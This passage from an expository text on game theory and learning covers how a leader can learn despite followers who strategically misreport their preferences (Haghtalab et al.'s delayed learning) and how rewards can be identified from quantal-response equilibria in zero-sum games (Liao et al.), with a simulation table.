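Suppose the buyer values a large bag at $10, with η = 1. If the shop learns this value, it will charge $8.71. While the shop is still charging $8, the buyer could act as if the bag were worth only $9, which would cost the buyer about 12 cents a week in V. If the shop then infers a value of $9, it will charge $8.28 instead of $8.71, which is worth about 23 cents a week to the buyer from then on. Ten weeks of pretending would cost about $1.20, and the buyer would recover that in less than six weeks at the lower price. The shop can't detect the pretence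 from its records, because the purchases perfectly fit a buyer who does value the bag at $9.

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, make such manipulation unprofitable by having the leader learn slowly. The leader ignores the follower's last D rounds when it chooses its policy, so a misleading action can't pay off until D rounds later. Let Γ be the follower's discount factor between rounds, which is separate from the γ it uses within an episode. If each round is worth between 0 and 1 to the follower, everything it could gain from misleading the leader is worth at most

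Γ^D / (1 − Γ)

today. The follower will never give up more than this in the current round. To keep the amount below ε, the leader needs a delay of about T_Γ log(T_Γ/ε) rounds, where T_Γ = 1/(1 − Γ). For ε = 0.01, that is 70 rounds at Γ = 0.9 and 922 at Γ = 0.99.

The follower in their model otherwise optimises perfectly, but the argument carries over to a quantal follower. The prospect of influencing later policies can change the difference between two action values, and therefore the inferred difference in reward, by at most Γ^D/(1 − Γ). The follower's payoffs must then lie between 0 and 1 with the entropy bonus or hidden shocks included.

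The argument relies mainly on the discounting assumption. The leader counts all rounds equally, whereas the follower cares less about later ones, so the leader loses less by waiting. As Γ approaches 1, the necessary delay grows without limit. Haghtalab and colleagues justify the assumption by supposing that the follower leaves with some probability in each round and another from the same population takes its place. This suits a shop with many passing customers better than a government facing a permanent rival. They also mention differential privacy, which limits how much any one participant can affect the result and which other researchers have used for the same purpose in auctions.

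Delay also slows the leader's learning. The simplest approach runs D copies of a learning algorithm in turn, which can multiply the leader's total loss by D. Haghtalab and colleagues reduce this loss by collecting responses in batches. In a security game with n targets, the leader's total loss over T rounds is then roughly proportional to n(log T + T_Γ), ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. For setting a price with unknown demand, it is roughly √T + T_Γ. In both cases, the term for the follower's patience, T_Γ, adds to the loss instead of multiplying it.

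Their algorithms must also handle the small distortions that remain. In a security game, a follower that is nearly indifferent between two targets can attack either one and lose almost nothing, so the leader can't reliably learn from its choice near the boundary. Their algorithm, Clinch, searches for the defence that leaves the attacker with the lowest payoff, and it never relies on locating a boundary exactly. The number of queries it needs is roughly proportional to n, compared with n³ for the best earlier method.

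If the leader doesn't know Γ, it can run several versions of its algorithm with longer and longer delays and keep only the possibilities that all of them allow. This works for security games and pricing, but T_Γ then multiplies the loss. By contrast, the optimistic leader of Chen and colleagues can change its policy after every episode, so a follower that understood the algorithm could benefit from misleading it almost at once.

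### If neither player leads

Sometimes both players choose at the same time and neither announces a policy. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, study this case in zero-sum games with several steps, where both players use quantal response and the observer knows η. The observer sees the states and both players' actions. At each step, player 1 chooses action a with probability

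μ(a|s) ∝ exp(η Σ_b ν(b|s) Q(s,a,b)),

and player 2 chooses b with probability

ν(b|s) ∝ exp(−η Σ_a μ(a|s) Q(s,a,b)).

For given payoffs, exactly one pair of policies satisfies both formulas. Computing that pair can be hard, but the observer can instead estimate μ and ν from the recorded actions and substitute them into the formulas, whose logarithms are linear in Q. This is the same idea as inferring future values from behaviour.

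One equilibrium contains little information. If both players have five actions, Q has 25 entries in each state, but the log ratios give only eight equations. A leader could get more equations by announcing other policies, but no one is experimenting here. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that Q at each step is a weighted sum of d known features, with the same weights in all states. The data determine these weights if and only if the equations from all states together have rank d.

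The reward at step h is then Q minus the discounted expected value of the next state. It is unique if and only if the rank condition holds at step h and every later step, because an ambiguity about later values carries back to earlier rewards. When the condition fails, Liao and colleagues define the identified set as all the rewards that lead to the observed policies and whose Q has weights of limited length. They estimate this set as follows:

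1. Estimate both players' choice probabilities at each step, either by counting or by fitting a logit model.
2. Keep all weights of limited length that nearly satisfy the equations. The permitted error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of episodes.
3. Calculate Q and V for each set of weights.
4. Estimate the expected next value by regression, and subtract it from Q to get the rewards.

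With high probability, the estimated set is within a distance of order 1/√T of the true one, so every reward in either set is that close to some reward in the other. The version based on counting requires the players to visit every state often enough, while the version with a logit model needs accuracy only on average over the states they visit.

In simulations of one-shot games, the estimated weights converged to the true ones when the rank condition held. When it failed, they didn't converge, but the equilibrium they implied still did. Liao and colleagues also simulated a game with four states, six steps and five actions per player, and averaged the results over 100 runs:

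| Sample size | Error in the reward | Error in the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

With ten times as much data, the equilibrium error fell almost threefold, close to the 1/√T rate. The reward error fell by less than half, and the last doubling of the sample reduced it by only 8%, compared with the 29% that a 1/√T rate would give. Liao and colleagues take the results as confirmation that their method is consistent. The slow decline looks more like a sign that the method is returning one of several rewards that fit the data, although the sample may be too small to show the final rate.

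This model isn't a substitute for the leader–follower one when a leader commits, because it would treat the leader's announced policy as a noisy response to the follower, and so as evidence about the reward. It also assumes that one player's loss is the other's gain, which is reasonable for an attacker and a defender but not for a shop and its customers, who can both benefit from a sale.
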